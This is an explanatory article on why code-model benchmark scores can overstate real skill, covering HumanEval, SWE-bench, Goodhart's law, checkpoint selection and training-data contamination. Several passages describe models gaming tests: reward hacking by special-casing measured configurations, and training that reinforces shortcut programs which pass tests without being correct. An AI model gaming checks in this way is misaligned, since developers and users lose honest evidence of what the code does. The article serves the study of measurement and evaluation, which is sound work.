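# Benchmark overfitting in code-generation models and how they perform in interactive and adversarial settings

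## How code models are tested and what benchmark overfitting means

Code-generation models are language models that write or change computer programs on request. Their developers measure them mainly with benchmarks, which are sets of programming tasks with tests attached. A grader runs the model's programs and calculates the percentage of tasks on which every test passes. AI companies publish this score in their launch announcements, and their customers rely on it too. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model.

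Benchmark overfitting is a gain in benchmark score that does not carry over to new tasks of the same kind. A model might score ten points higher on a fixed set of 500 bug fixes but be no better at fixing similar bugs outside the set. Such a gain is hard to tell from a real one, partly because a model can also score lower on new tasks if they are harder.

### Short functions: HumanEval and pass@k

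HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python problems, has strongly influenced how code models are tested. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) released it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, along with Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code from GitHub. Each problem gives the model the first line of a function and a docstring, a short English description that often includes an example or two. The model writes the rest of the function, and the grader then runs an average of 7.7 tests per problem.

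One of the easiest problems is to write a function named incr_list, which can be done correctly in one line. The function's docstring reads "Return list with elements incremented by 1", and its first example turns [1, 2, 3] into [2, 3, 4].

Chen and colleagues chose to test the generated code by running it. Earlier evaluations often compared the model's text with a reference solution, but the same program can be written correctly in many ways, and Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than right ones did. Leaked answers were also a concern from the start of this format. The team wrote all the problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, which already contained solutions to existing problem collections.

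A model's answer varies from one attempt to the next. The largest Codex model got incr_list right on about 90% of attempts, and another HumanEval problem on about 0.5%. The usual metric, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts passes. To estimate it, the evaluator draws n attempts at a problem, counts the number c that pass all the tests, and computes

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

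where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n, all come from the n−c failures. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

If 3 of 10 attempts pass, then n = 10 and c = 3. For k = 1, the fraction of selections containing only failures is 7/10, so pass@1 is 0.3, the share of attempts that passed. For k = 5, there are C(7, 5) = 21 ways to pick five failures and C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick any five attempts. The fraction is 21/252, or about 0.083, so pass@5 is about 0.917. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ gives 0.832. Chen and colleagues show that it is biased, so they use the longer formula (with n = 200).

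Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt per problem (pass@1) and 70.2% with 100 attempts. The second figure somewhat overstates the model's usefulness, because someone must pick the working program out of the hundred, and a programmer who has no tests yet cannot do that. Most later results are therefore reported as pass@1.

HumanEval is now mostly of historical interest because strong models reached its ceiling long ago and its problems are widely available online. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that Baidu's recent ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base model reproduced 96% of the problems and their reference solutions word for word without having them in its input.

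### Whole repositories: SWE-bench

Professional programmers usually change large existing projects and rarely write isolated functions. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the *SWE-bench* benchmark from records of changes to existing projects on GitHub. Users there file "issues" to report bugs or request features, and developers respond with "pull requests", which propose changes to the code. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that resolved an issue, changed the project's tests, and made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

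In each task, the model gets the text of the issue and the whole codebase as it stood before the fix. It has to produce a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove. The human developers' own fix, called the gold patch, is the reference solution. The model's patch must pass two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and must pass after the patch, which checks that the problem is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests pass on the old code and must still pass after the patch, which checks that it hasn't broken anything else. The model has no access to the gold patch or these tests.

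One task comes from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. According to the issue, a function called kernS crashes on the expression (2*x)/(x-1) because the code uses a variable before giving it a value. The fail-to-pass test calls kernS on that expression and checks the answer. This task is small, but the average task has a 195-word issue, a codebase of 438,000 lines, and a gold patch of 33 lines, so much of the work is finding where to make the change. Claude 2, the best model at launch, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. For repository benchmarks, pass@1 is usually called the "resolve rate".

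A language model only produces text, so to work on a repository it needs a scaffold, the software that lets it read files, run commands and edit code. *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) uses one of the simplest, mini-SWE-agent. At each turn the model writes a short thought and a terminal command, and the scaffold runs the command and returns the output. GPT-4's score on a 300-task subset of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). A resolve rate therefore measures the model and scaffold together, and the SWE-bench leaderboard has a separate "Bash Only" ranking for comparing models alone.

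Most of the later evidence on overfitting comes from two benchmarks derived from SWE-bench. SWE-bench Verified is a 500-task subset that OpenAI published in August 2024, after professional developers screened 1,699 of the original tasks for vague issues and unfair tests. SWE-bench Pro is a newer and harder collection from the data company Scale AI. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) report in *SWE-Bench Pro* that the gold patches average 107 lines across four files, and that each task comes with a written list of requirements and, where the tests depend on them, the names of the functions to create. Of the benchmark's 1,865 tasks, 731 are public, 276 come from the private code of startups, and 858 stay hidden so that Scale AI can later check for overfitting to the public ones.

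OpenAI has since stopped recommending either set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision for the first, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* does so for the second. Newer benchmarks are designed to avoid public project history. DeepSWE, for instance, has 113 tasks that its makers wrote from scratch. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports pass@1 on DeepSWE as the share of attempts that pass over four full runs.

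### One task in three kinds of evaluation

HumanEval and the SWE-bench family are static benchmarks, meaning the task is fully specified at the start, the tests are fixed, and the grader scores each attempt once. The incr_list problem can show what changes when an evaluation drops one of these conditions.

In an interactive evaluation, the model receives information over several exchanges, in response to what it does. *HumanEvalComm* (2024) rewrites HumanEval problems so that their descriptions are ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete. For example, its version of incr_list no longer says how much to increase each element, so the model should first ask. Once the model is told "by one", the programming is as trivial as before, and the score depends on whether the model noticed that something was missing.

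*When Benchmarks Talk* (Pan, Shar and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general method for turning a static task into an interactive one. A language model first shortens the full problem statement to a single sentence. One problem is to calculate how long an airline passenger waits for lunch, and the short version leaves out the order in which the attendants serve the seats. A user simulator, which is a second language model playing the human user, has the full problem and a correct solution. It comments on each attempt for up to five rounds, and the model being tested has to recover the missing details from those comments.

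An adversarial evaluation adds something that tries to make the code or the model fail. Suppose a model solves incr_list by recursion: it adds one to the first element, then calls the same function on the rest of the list. That program passes any test with a short list. A search procedure that tries ever longer inputs will soon find one that crashes it, since Python by default stops a function that calls itself about a thousand levels deep. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) applied the idea to all of HumanEval by generating many additional test inputs, and pass@1 fell by as much as 19.3%. (Once someone freezes and publishes the extra tests, they form a new static benchmark.)

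The adversary can also be another program. In CodeClash, a benchmark from Yang and colleagues, two models each maintain a program that plays a game such as poker or simulated tank combat. In each round, both models edit their code, the programs play each other, and both models receive the match logs. The incr_list task, adding one to each element of a list, has no opponent that could make it harder.

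### Why a high score may not carry over

Contamination is the best-known explanation when a model does well on a static benchmark but worse than expected elsewhere. It means that the benchmark's problems or solutions were in the training data, and the model reproduces answers it could not have worked out.

Selection can also raise a benchmark score, even if no test problems have leaked. Developers try many training recipes, settings and scaffolds and keep whatever scores highest, so they accumulate choices that happen to suit the benchmark's tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses the slang word "benchmaxxing" for the deliberate form of this overfitting, in which a developer trains on imitations of the test problems or tunes the model to the benchmark's answer format.

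The tests themselves may also be faulty. Some accept wrong programs, as the short lists did with the recursive incr_list. Others reject correct programs over a detail missing from the task description, which favours any model that has seen the original solution.

Gaming, or reward hacking, means earning the score without doing the intended work. For example, a program for incr_list could recognise the lists in the tests and return stored answers. Real cases are subtler. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three leading models improve programs for graphics processors over repeated rounds, and kept a new version only if it ran faster on a few measured configurations. The prompts did not tell the models to cheat. One winning program included special code for a setting that all the measured configurations shared. It ran 8.14 times as fast as the starting program in that setting,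 but slightly slower than the starting program on a configuration held back until the end.

The remaining explanation is that the new setting may be harder, or may require a skill the benchmark never measured, even though the benchmark score isn't distorted. For example, a model might write a perfect incr_list from the full description but guess instead of asking when the description omits the number to add. This is not overfitting to HumanEval, because HumanEval never tested whether a model asks questions.

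Contamination, selection on the score and gaming all produce overfitting in the sense defined above, since each can raise the benchmark score without improving performance on new tasks of the same kind. Faulty tests contribute to overfitting when training or selection starts to reward programs that fit the fault. A faulty test that affects every model equally only adds measurement error.

A piece of bookkeeping from image recognition makes the distinction exact. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the difference between results on an old and a new test set into three parts. In terms of scores, with "true rate" for the score a model would get on an unlimited supply of tasks of one kind:

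old score − new score = (old score − true rate on old kind) + (true rate on old kind − true rate on new kind) + (true rate on new kind − new score)

The first bracket is overfitting to the test set. The second is the change in the tasks, including their difficulty. The third is luck in drawing the new sample, which is not negligible for code benchmarks because a score near 50% on 500 tasks has a 95% margin of error of about four points either way. If a model scores 80% on a benchmark, would solve 72% of all tasks of that kind, and solves 60% of a harder kind, then 8 points of the 20-point drop are overfitting and 12 are difficulty, although in practice nobody observes the 72%.

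To distinguish overfitting from a harder test, Recht and colleagues compared many models on new test sets for two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, built by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, probably because the new images were slightly harder rather than because models had overfit after a decade of tuning on the old ones. The models kept almost the same order, and each point gained on the old test set corresponded to 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. If later models had merely adapted to the old images, their advantage should have shrunk. This is good evidence that a drop in accuracy alone proves little. It is weaker evidence that code benchmarks are equally safe, since code models learn from web data that may contain the test answers.

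The SWE-bench Pro results are ambiguous in the same way. Deng and colleagues report that GPT-5 resolved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of those from private startup code, while Claude Sonnet 4 resolved 42.7% and 9.1%. Leaked public code could explain part of these gaps, but so could the difficulty of unfamiliar commercial software, which is how Deng and colleagues interpret them. The 858 hidden tasks would allow a fairer comparison because they mirror the public set but come from different repositories.

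Comparisons across models can be more informative. Jain, Han and colleagues (2025), in *LiveCodeBench*, tested models on recent programming-contest problems and found two clusters. Some models did well on both these problems and HumanEval, while others, mostly fine-tuned open models, did well only on HumanEval. Harder problems would lower every model's score, so the split suggests some overfitting in the second group.

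Training aimed at a benchmark has had mixed results. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) examined public models tuned for SWE-bench. They clearly beat their base models on SWE-bench, but generally not on LiveCodeBench or on a set of tasks built around the web framework Django. This shows a narrow gain, but whether it is also overfitting depends on how the tuned models would do on new tasks in the SWE-bench format. Gains can also be broader. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), a model trained by trial and error on coding tasks improved on all six benchmarks tried, including by more than 14 points on each of the two that used scaffolds it hadn't seen in training.

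## Why optimising a score can stop improving the skill it measures

Developers cannot directly measure whether a model writes correct code, so they optimise a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real goal. For code models, the proxy is usually the share of tasks on which the tests pass. The score and the skill tend to rise together at first, because writing better programs is an effective way to pass more tests. Once there is an easier way to raise the score, it rises without a matching improvement in skill. This can happen when developers publish whichever version of a model scores highest, reward the model during training for passing tests, or train it on tasks that resemble the benchmark.

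### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen.

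In the regressional variant, the score equals the true skill plus some noise, so picking the highest score partly selects for noise. A team that keeps the best-scoring of twenty model versions will tend to keep one whose score was raised by luck. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

The extremal variant appears when the link between score and skill holds in the ordinary range but fails at extreme values. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for. A model that goes from 30% to 60% on a coding benchmark has very likely become a better programmer. A rise from 96% to 99% may not reflect better programming, because the last unsolved tasks may be the ones with faulty tests, which a model passes only by matching the fault. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that this variant is harder to anticipate than the regressional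 one, because the behaviour changes sharply as the optimisation gets stronger.

A causal Goodhart effect occurs when someone tries to reach a goal by raising a measure that correlates with it but doesn't cause it. Models that do well on short puzzles usually do well on larger programs too, because broad training on code improves both. Suppose a developer adds thousands of short puzzles to the training data. The model's puzzle score goes up, but it may get no better at writing larger programs.

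The adversarial variant needs a second party with different goals. If a company buys whichever model has the highest published score, a vendor has a reason to train on imitations of the test problems. Manheim and Garrabrant relate this to the "cobra effect", named after a story in which British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them.

Whether optimising an imperfect score does harm can depend on how the score's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a simple model in which the measured score is the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, raising the score still advances the goal, but by less than the score increases. If very large errors are common enough (a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), the score and the goal are negatively correlated among the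 top scores. By this reasoning, ordinary noise in a coding benchmark wastes some effort, but a few worthless programs that pass every test can make optimisation harmful, because a strong enough search will find them.

### Picking the highest score

During training, developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, and eventually publish one. Suppose a team has 20 checkpoints that are all equally good: each would solve 70% of an unlimited supply of HumanEval-style problems. The team tests each one on 164 problems, with one attempt per problem. The standard error of each score is

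√(0.7 × 0.3 / 164) ≈ 0.036, or 3.6 points.

The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The winning checkpoint will therefore score about 76.7%. Its expected score on new problems is still 70%, so the team has gained nothing by choosing it.

This calculation overstates the effect because it assumes that the checkpoints' errors are independent. All 20 checkpoints are tested on the same 164 problems. If those happen to be easy, every score goes up without changing which checkpoint scores highest. Related checkpoints also tend to fail on the same problems. If the results of any two have a correlation of ρ, the gain from picking the luckiest is multiplied by √(1−ρ).

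*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured this kind of similarity in 66 image classifiers. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. This is a correlation of roughly 0.6. The same correlation among the 20 checkpoints would reduce the 6.7 points to 4.2. Checkpoints from a single training run are probably more alike than classifiers from different research groups.

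A larger benchmark also helps:

| Problems in the benchmark | Standard error (points) | Best of 20, independent errors | Best of 20, correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 164 (HumanEval) | 3.6 | +6.7 | +4.2 |
| 500 (SWE-bench Verified) | 2.0 | +3.8 | +2.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | +0.9 | +0.5 |

Even with 500 problems, chance in which problems a benchmark includes can reorder models that score a point or two apart. Running each problem many times removes only the randomness of individual attempts.

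In practice some checkpoints are better than others, and picking the top scorer is still the best bet. Its lead will just be smaller on new problems. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for this case. When skill and noise are independent and both normally distributed, the share of a lead that is real is, on average,

variance of skill / (variance of skill + variance of noise).

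If the checkpoints' true pass rates have a standard deviation of 2 points, this share is about 24% with 164 problems and 49% with 500. A checkpoint that scores 5 points above the average would then have a true pass rate about 1.2 points above the average with 164 problems and 2.4 points above it with 500.

Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024), in *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, compare choosing checkpoints by their HumanEval score to p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many analyses and reports the one that gives a significant result. They consider the defence that developers could treat HumanEval as a development set, meant for tuning, and everyday use as the real test. They reply that a development set is only useful if it resembles actual use, and HumanEval covers one narrow type of problem at one level of difficulty.

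Researchers wrote 161 new Python problems, called LBPP, and tested 28 models on them. Mistral Large fell from first place on HumanEval, with 92%, to fifth on LBPP, with 50%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from third to first. Overfitting could produce such changes, but so could greater difficulty or sampling error. LBPP is harder by design, since its writers had to come up with problems that a strong model failed to solve. With 161 problems, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 4 points, and Mistral Large was only 3 or 4 points behind the models in third and fourth place. Across all the models, scores on the two benchmarks were strongly correlated.

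Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, provides more direct evidence of selection. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Arena let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. To see how much luck could raise the best score, Singh and colleagues entered one model twice under different names. The two copies got ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model got 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

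The margins of error were around 20 points, so a 17-point gap between identical models is unsurprising. A company that can enter many versions and withdraw all but one benefits from this noise. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.) These figures don't apply to code benchmarks, which use tests instead of voters, but a developer can still run a public code benchmark on 27 versions of a model and announce the best result.

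### Rewarding programs that pass the tests

Reinforcement learning uses the score to change the model itself, whereas selection only chooses among existing models. The model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the behaviour in the rewarded attempts more likely. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method for code, in which the model writes a program, the training system runs it against hidden tests, and the model gets a reward if the program passes.

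The reward and the goal are then two different quantities:

R = 1 if the tests pass, and 0 otherwise

C = 1 if the code is correct, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the model can approach a problem in two ways. It can try to solve it honestly, which works with probability p. Or it can take a shortcut, writing code that doesn't solve the problem but passes the tests with probability q. To keep things simple, assume that correct code always passes and that failed honest attempts never do. If the model takes the shortcut in a share s of its attempts, then

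average reward = (1 − s)p + sq

average correctness = (1 − s)p

Increasing s changes the reward at a rate of q − p and correctness at a rate of −p. Using more shortcuts always lowers the share of correct programs, but it raises the reward whenever q is greater than p. On an easy problem with p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, training discourages the shortcut. On a hard problem with p = 0.02 and the same q, training encourages it. If the model starts out using shortcuts 5% of the time on the hard problem and ends up using only shortcuts, its pass rate rises from 3.4% to 30% while the share of correct programs falls from 1.9% to zero.

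Early on, the shortcut accounts for a large share of the rewarded attempts on the hard problem because few attempts pass without it. When 5% of attempts use the shortcut, 1.5% of all attempts pass with it and 1.9% pass without it, so it accounts for 44% of the rewarded attempts. On the easy problem, it accounts for less than 2%.

The damage can barely show in the totals. Suppose half the problems in a training set are easy and half are hard, with the values of p and q above. A model that always works honestly passes 46% of the time, and all the programs that pass are correct. A model that can tell the two kinds of problem apart, and takes the shortcut only on the hard ones, passes 60% of the time, but only 45% of its programs are correct.

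A program can pass tests through a shortcut that doesn't look like cheating. If a function must answer yes or no, and three tests use random inputs whose correct answers are equally likely to be either, a program that always returns "yes" passes all three with probability 1/8. That is about six times the 0.02 success rate of honest attempts at the hard problem. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists yes-or-no outputs, inaccurate tests and ambiguous problems among the cases where rewards based on model-written tests can fail.

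Partial credit, where the reward equals the fraction of tests passed, gives a model's genuine attempts at hard problems a learning signal more often than all-or-nothing reward does. But it also gives about half the reward to a program that always returns "yes" on hard problems with yes-or-no answers. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compared the two kinds of reward across several base models and two training algorithms, and partial credit did not consistently improve final performance.

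The two-option model leaves out some things that help the developer. A shortcut that the code model never tries can't earn a reward, so training can't reinforce it. Better tests lower q. Most importantly, training can raise p on problems where honest attempts already succeed sometimes. This is why reinforcement learning on tests can produce real skill, as in the earlier example of a model that improved on all six benchmarks tried. The risk is concentrated on problems that the model can't solve but whose tests it can pass. Researchers have since caught models taking such shortcuts.

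Gao and colleagues made an early measurement of how a proxy diverges from the goal during optimisation. They studied general text, where the reward usually comes from a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer people would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in their place. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels and then optimised a language model against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

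When they optimised by generating n answers and keeping the one the proxy rated highest, the gold score followed

gold score = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the optimised model has moved from the original one (the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence), and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole improvement is gone. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve with log d in place of the second d. Larger proxies and proxies with more training data gave better results.

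Regressional noise alone can't explain this fall. Under the assumptions of the variance formula above, the gold score should keep rising with the proxy score, though more slowly. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors had a different distribution or that other Goodhart effects also contributed.

Their curve doesn't predict what will happen with code, because a test suite makes different mistakes from a learned reward model. But p and q could still produce a similar rise and fall. Early in training, most of the available reward comes from honest improvement on moderately difficult problems. Once the model has mastered those, the remaining reward comes from the hardest problems, where a shortcut may yield more reward than an honest attempt.

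More recent work on code shows that results depend heavily on the quality of the measurement. Chambon and colleagues wanted programs that were fast as well as correct. When they only added running time to the reward, the programs became barely faster and sometimes more of them failed, partly because noise in the timing overwhelmed the signal. They then built larger tests and a better-calibrated timing system, and adapted the reward and the training algorithm. On their own set of problems, the share of first attempts that were correct and met a strict speed standard rose from 18.0% to 31.3% for a small model and from 30.7% to 50.4% for a larger one.

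### Training on the task format

Developers can also raise a score by training the model on the type of task in the benchmark. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task". They distinguish it from training on the test data, which is widely considered wrong. They do not regard practising the task as malpractice, and it may be unavoidable. A developer whose customers want bugs fixed has good reason to train on bug fixes, and a model that has never seen a patch file may fail a repository task for reasons that have little to do with programming.

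Two models are hard to compare when they have had different amounts of practice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied 56 base models, which haven't yet had the final training that turns them into assistants, using MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. With the same amount of computing power used in training, models from after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than earlier ones. This looks like a large improvement in how well developers train models.

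The researchers then gave all 56 models the same additional training on tasks of each type. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on both MMLU and GSM8K, which was not statistically significant. In another experiment, they gave this training to only some of the older models. Those models scored about 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K than the untrained ones, which is close to the original gap between the older and newer models.

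Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation. Two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, are usually scored by checking which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the text, and the newer models had no advantage under that method. When the researchers turned the same questions into MMLU-style multiple choice, the newer models were clearly ahead, because they had become better at multiple-choice questions in general.

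The gain carries over to new questions of the same kind, so it isn't benchmark overfitting as defined here. The score can still mislead a buyer who treats it as a measure of knowledge or reasoning. The experiments covered knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, so they don't show how large the effect is in code, but code benchmarks have plenty of format to learn, such as the layout of a patch or the commands of a particular scaffold. The mixed results of tuning models for SWE-bench are what one would expect if part of the gain came from learning the format.

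An experiment by Matton and colleagues suggests that score gains can depend on something narrower than a benchmark's format. They added evol-instruct, a popular set of machine-generated coding exercises, to the training data of one of Cohere's models. The model's HumanEval score rose by 9%, and its score on MBPP, another set of short Python problems, rose by 2%. Its LBPP score did not change, although LBPP has nearly the same format. The exercises may have covered the kind of easy problem found in HumanEval, or they may have contained reworded HumanEval problems, since Matton and colleagues found some prompts that were equivalent in meaning. The model may also have improved slightly, with LBPP too hard to show it.

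As a remedy, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model the same practice before comparing them. For code, this would mean training each model on the same repository tasks before running the benchmark. An outside evaluator can do this only if the developer allows further training of the model.

### How well reused tests have held up

The theory of test reuse suggests that benchmark scores should quickly become unreliable. If a researcher fixes k models in advance and tests them all on n examples, the largest error among their scores grows roughly with √(log k / n). If the researcher uses earlier scores to design later models, the largest error can grow with √(k/n), as Mania and colleagues explain. Going from 100 models to 10,000 multiplies the first quantity by 1.4 and the second by 10. Developers often do use earlier scores to design later models, and *On Hyperparameter Tuning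 on the Test Set* (2026) describes tuning a model's settings on the test data as common practice.

Yet researchers have found little of this damage in other areas of machine learning. Models ranked in almost the same order on the new image tests built by Recht and colleagues as on the original tests, which had been reused for a decade. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) examined 120 competitions on Kaggle, which splits each test set in two. Contestants see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, but their scores on the private part decide the final ranking. Comparing the two scores gives a cleaner test of overfitting than building a new test set, because the split is usually random and both parts are equally hard.

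Some of these competitions had as many as 35,000 submissions, but overfitting typically accounted for less than one percentage point of accuracy. Most of the exceptions had test sets that were very small (one had only 90 public examples) or weren't split randomly. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against this kind of overfitting.

There are several explanations for why models overfit test sets less in practice than theory suggests. One is that the models are similar to each other. Another, from Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, is that researchers mostly respond to clear improvements over the previous best, so they learn little about the quirks of the test set. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) discusses a third approach, which estimates overfitting by how much information it takes to describe the model to an expert who knows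 the field but nothing that could have leaked from the test set. Choosing one of 20 checkpoints passes on at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, which leaves very little room for memorised answers.

These findings should carry over to code models when developers do nothing more than pick the best of several versions by overall score. The score is then likely to be inflated by a few points, and large gains are likely to be real. But code benchmarks differ from Kaggle competitions in three important ways. HumanEval and SWE-bench Verified are far below the suggested minimum size. Code models may have trained on the solutions, which would give them far more than 4.3 bits of information, whereas Kaggle contestants never saw the correct answers to the test examples. Finally, a weak test suite can accept a wrong program, but Kaggle's final rankings did not depend on a grader that could make this kind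 of mistake.

Developers of code models also get much more feedback than a single score. Anyone who runs SWE-bench Verified can see which of the 500 tasks failed and read the logs. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that the protection described by Blum and Hardt can weaken when there are many ways to be the best. They attacked four language-model benchmarks, each with five to ten tasks. Their program submitted thousands of random combinations of two models, up to 32,768 per benchmark, and used the feedback to build a final entry.

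When the benchmark revealed only new records in the overall score, the attacker took first place on the reused questions but not on the held-back ones in 49% of trials. When it also revealed results for every entry that no earlier entry had beaten in every respect, the attacker did so in 95% of trials. These attacks were deliberate, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development leads to the same problem.

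Correlations between benchmarks are another reason not to dismiss the scores. If each score mostly reflected tricks specific to one test, a model's rank on one benchmark would be a poor predictor of its rank on another. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean an identical order. The figure is 0.79 for pairs within the same category, such as coding or mathematics, and 0.68 for pairs across categories. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that a single component, which it interprets as general capability, accounts for about half the variation in scores.

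Scores can be inflated even when the correlation is strong. If overfitting added five points to every model's score, the order would stay the same. The correlations also depend on which models are in the sample. Epoch AI notes that one of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. A correlation of 0.73 across the whole field is much less reassuring for someone choosing between two current models with similar scores.

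## Benchmark problems and solutions in the training data

Developers train code models on large collections of public text and code, and most coding benchmarks are public too, so contamination is hard to avoid. Contamination is fairly easy to show for a single problem, but its effect on a benchmark score is much harder to measure because the model might have solved the leaked problems without having seen them.

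### How test problems get in

The simplest way for benchmark problems to enter training data is direct copying. Matton and colleagues searched GitHub for the text of each HumanEval problem and found every one at least 43 times, with a median of 99. Many of the hits were exact duplicates, apparently because people had copied the whole benchmark into their own projects. Training data collected from GitHub will therefore contain many copies of HumanEval.

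Repository benchmarks can leak into training data even if nobody copies them. SWE-bench tasks come from the history of public projects, whose maintainers merged the gold patches into the code. A model trained on a later copy of a project may have seen the fix, and release notes and online discussions describe many of the changes.

Matton and colleagues also describe how benchmark problems can enter training data through customer requests. Outside testers run benchmarks on a model through the company's programming interface. If the company later turns a sample of customer requests into training data, the test problems are included, sometimes reworded. The researchers gave one commercial system HumanEval prompts with parts removed, so that the instructions no longer determined the answer, and the system still returned the benchmark's exact solutions. It had evidently seen the problems, but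 the result doesn't show by which route.

Test problems can also enter the training data through synthetic data, meaning exercises written by a language model. Typically, a model writes solutions and tests for a large set of prompts, and the developer keeps the solutions that pass. If the prompts include disguised benchmark problems, the training set will too. Matton and colleagues compared HumanEval and their own LBPP problems with evol-instruct, the collection of 110,000 exercises that raised one model's HumanEval score but not its LBPP score. They used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. Most HumanEval problems had a close neighbour in evol-instruct, while the LBPP problems were less similar to it.

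This similarity doesn't prove that anyone copied HumanEval. The number of short, self-contained programming exercises is limited, so a big enough collection may cover most of them by chance.

### Why filters miss copies

Many developers try to remove benchmark problems before training. Their filters usually look for identical runs of words or compare short fingerprints computed from the text. These methods suit ordinary prose better than code, because renaming a variable can defeat an exact match without changing what the program does. A looser filter can wrongly match problems that are different. Matton and colleagues point out that "return true if string is float" and "return true if string is verb" differ by one word but need completely different programs.

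The Stack is a large public collection of code whose creators used string matching to remove HumanEval and MBPP problems. *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (Riddell, Ni and Cohan, 2024) still found matches in The Stack's Python files for 18.9% of HumanEval's reference solutions and 20.8% of MBPP's.

### Searching the training data

Riddell and colleagues first slid each reference solution along the training files and counted how many characters would have to change to make the two texts match. They kept the 500 closest passages for each problem and ran a plagiarism detector on them. The detector, designed for programming courses, compares the structure of two programs and ignores names and layout. They estimated that running such a comparison on all of The Stack's Python files would take 520,000 processor-hours for MBPP alone. Each method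 gives a similarity score from 0 to 100, and they used the higher one.

The two methods catch different copies. One MBPP solution appeared in The Stack almost word for word, but mostly as a comment, which Python ignores when it runs a program. This match scored 91 on the text comparison and 0 on the structural comparison. Another solution, which checks whether all the items in a list are different, matched a graph function that had the same structure but different names. That match scored 79 on text and 93 on structure.

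StarCoderBase, a 15.5-billion-parameter model trained on The Stack, solved 72% of the MBPP problems in the top 10% for similarity to its training data and 22% of those in the bottom 10%. This gap alone doesn't show that memorization helped, because easy problems tend to have common solutions and are therefore more likely to have a match in the training data.

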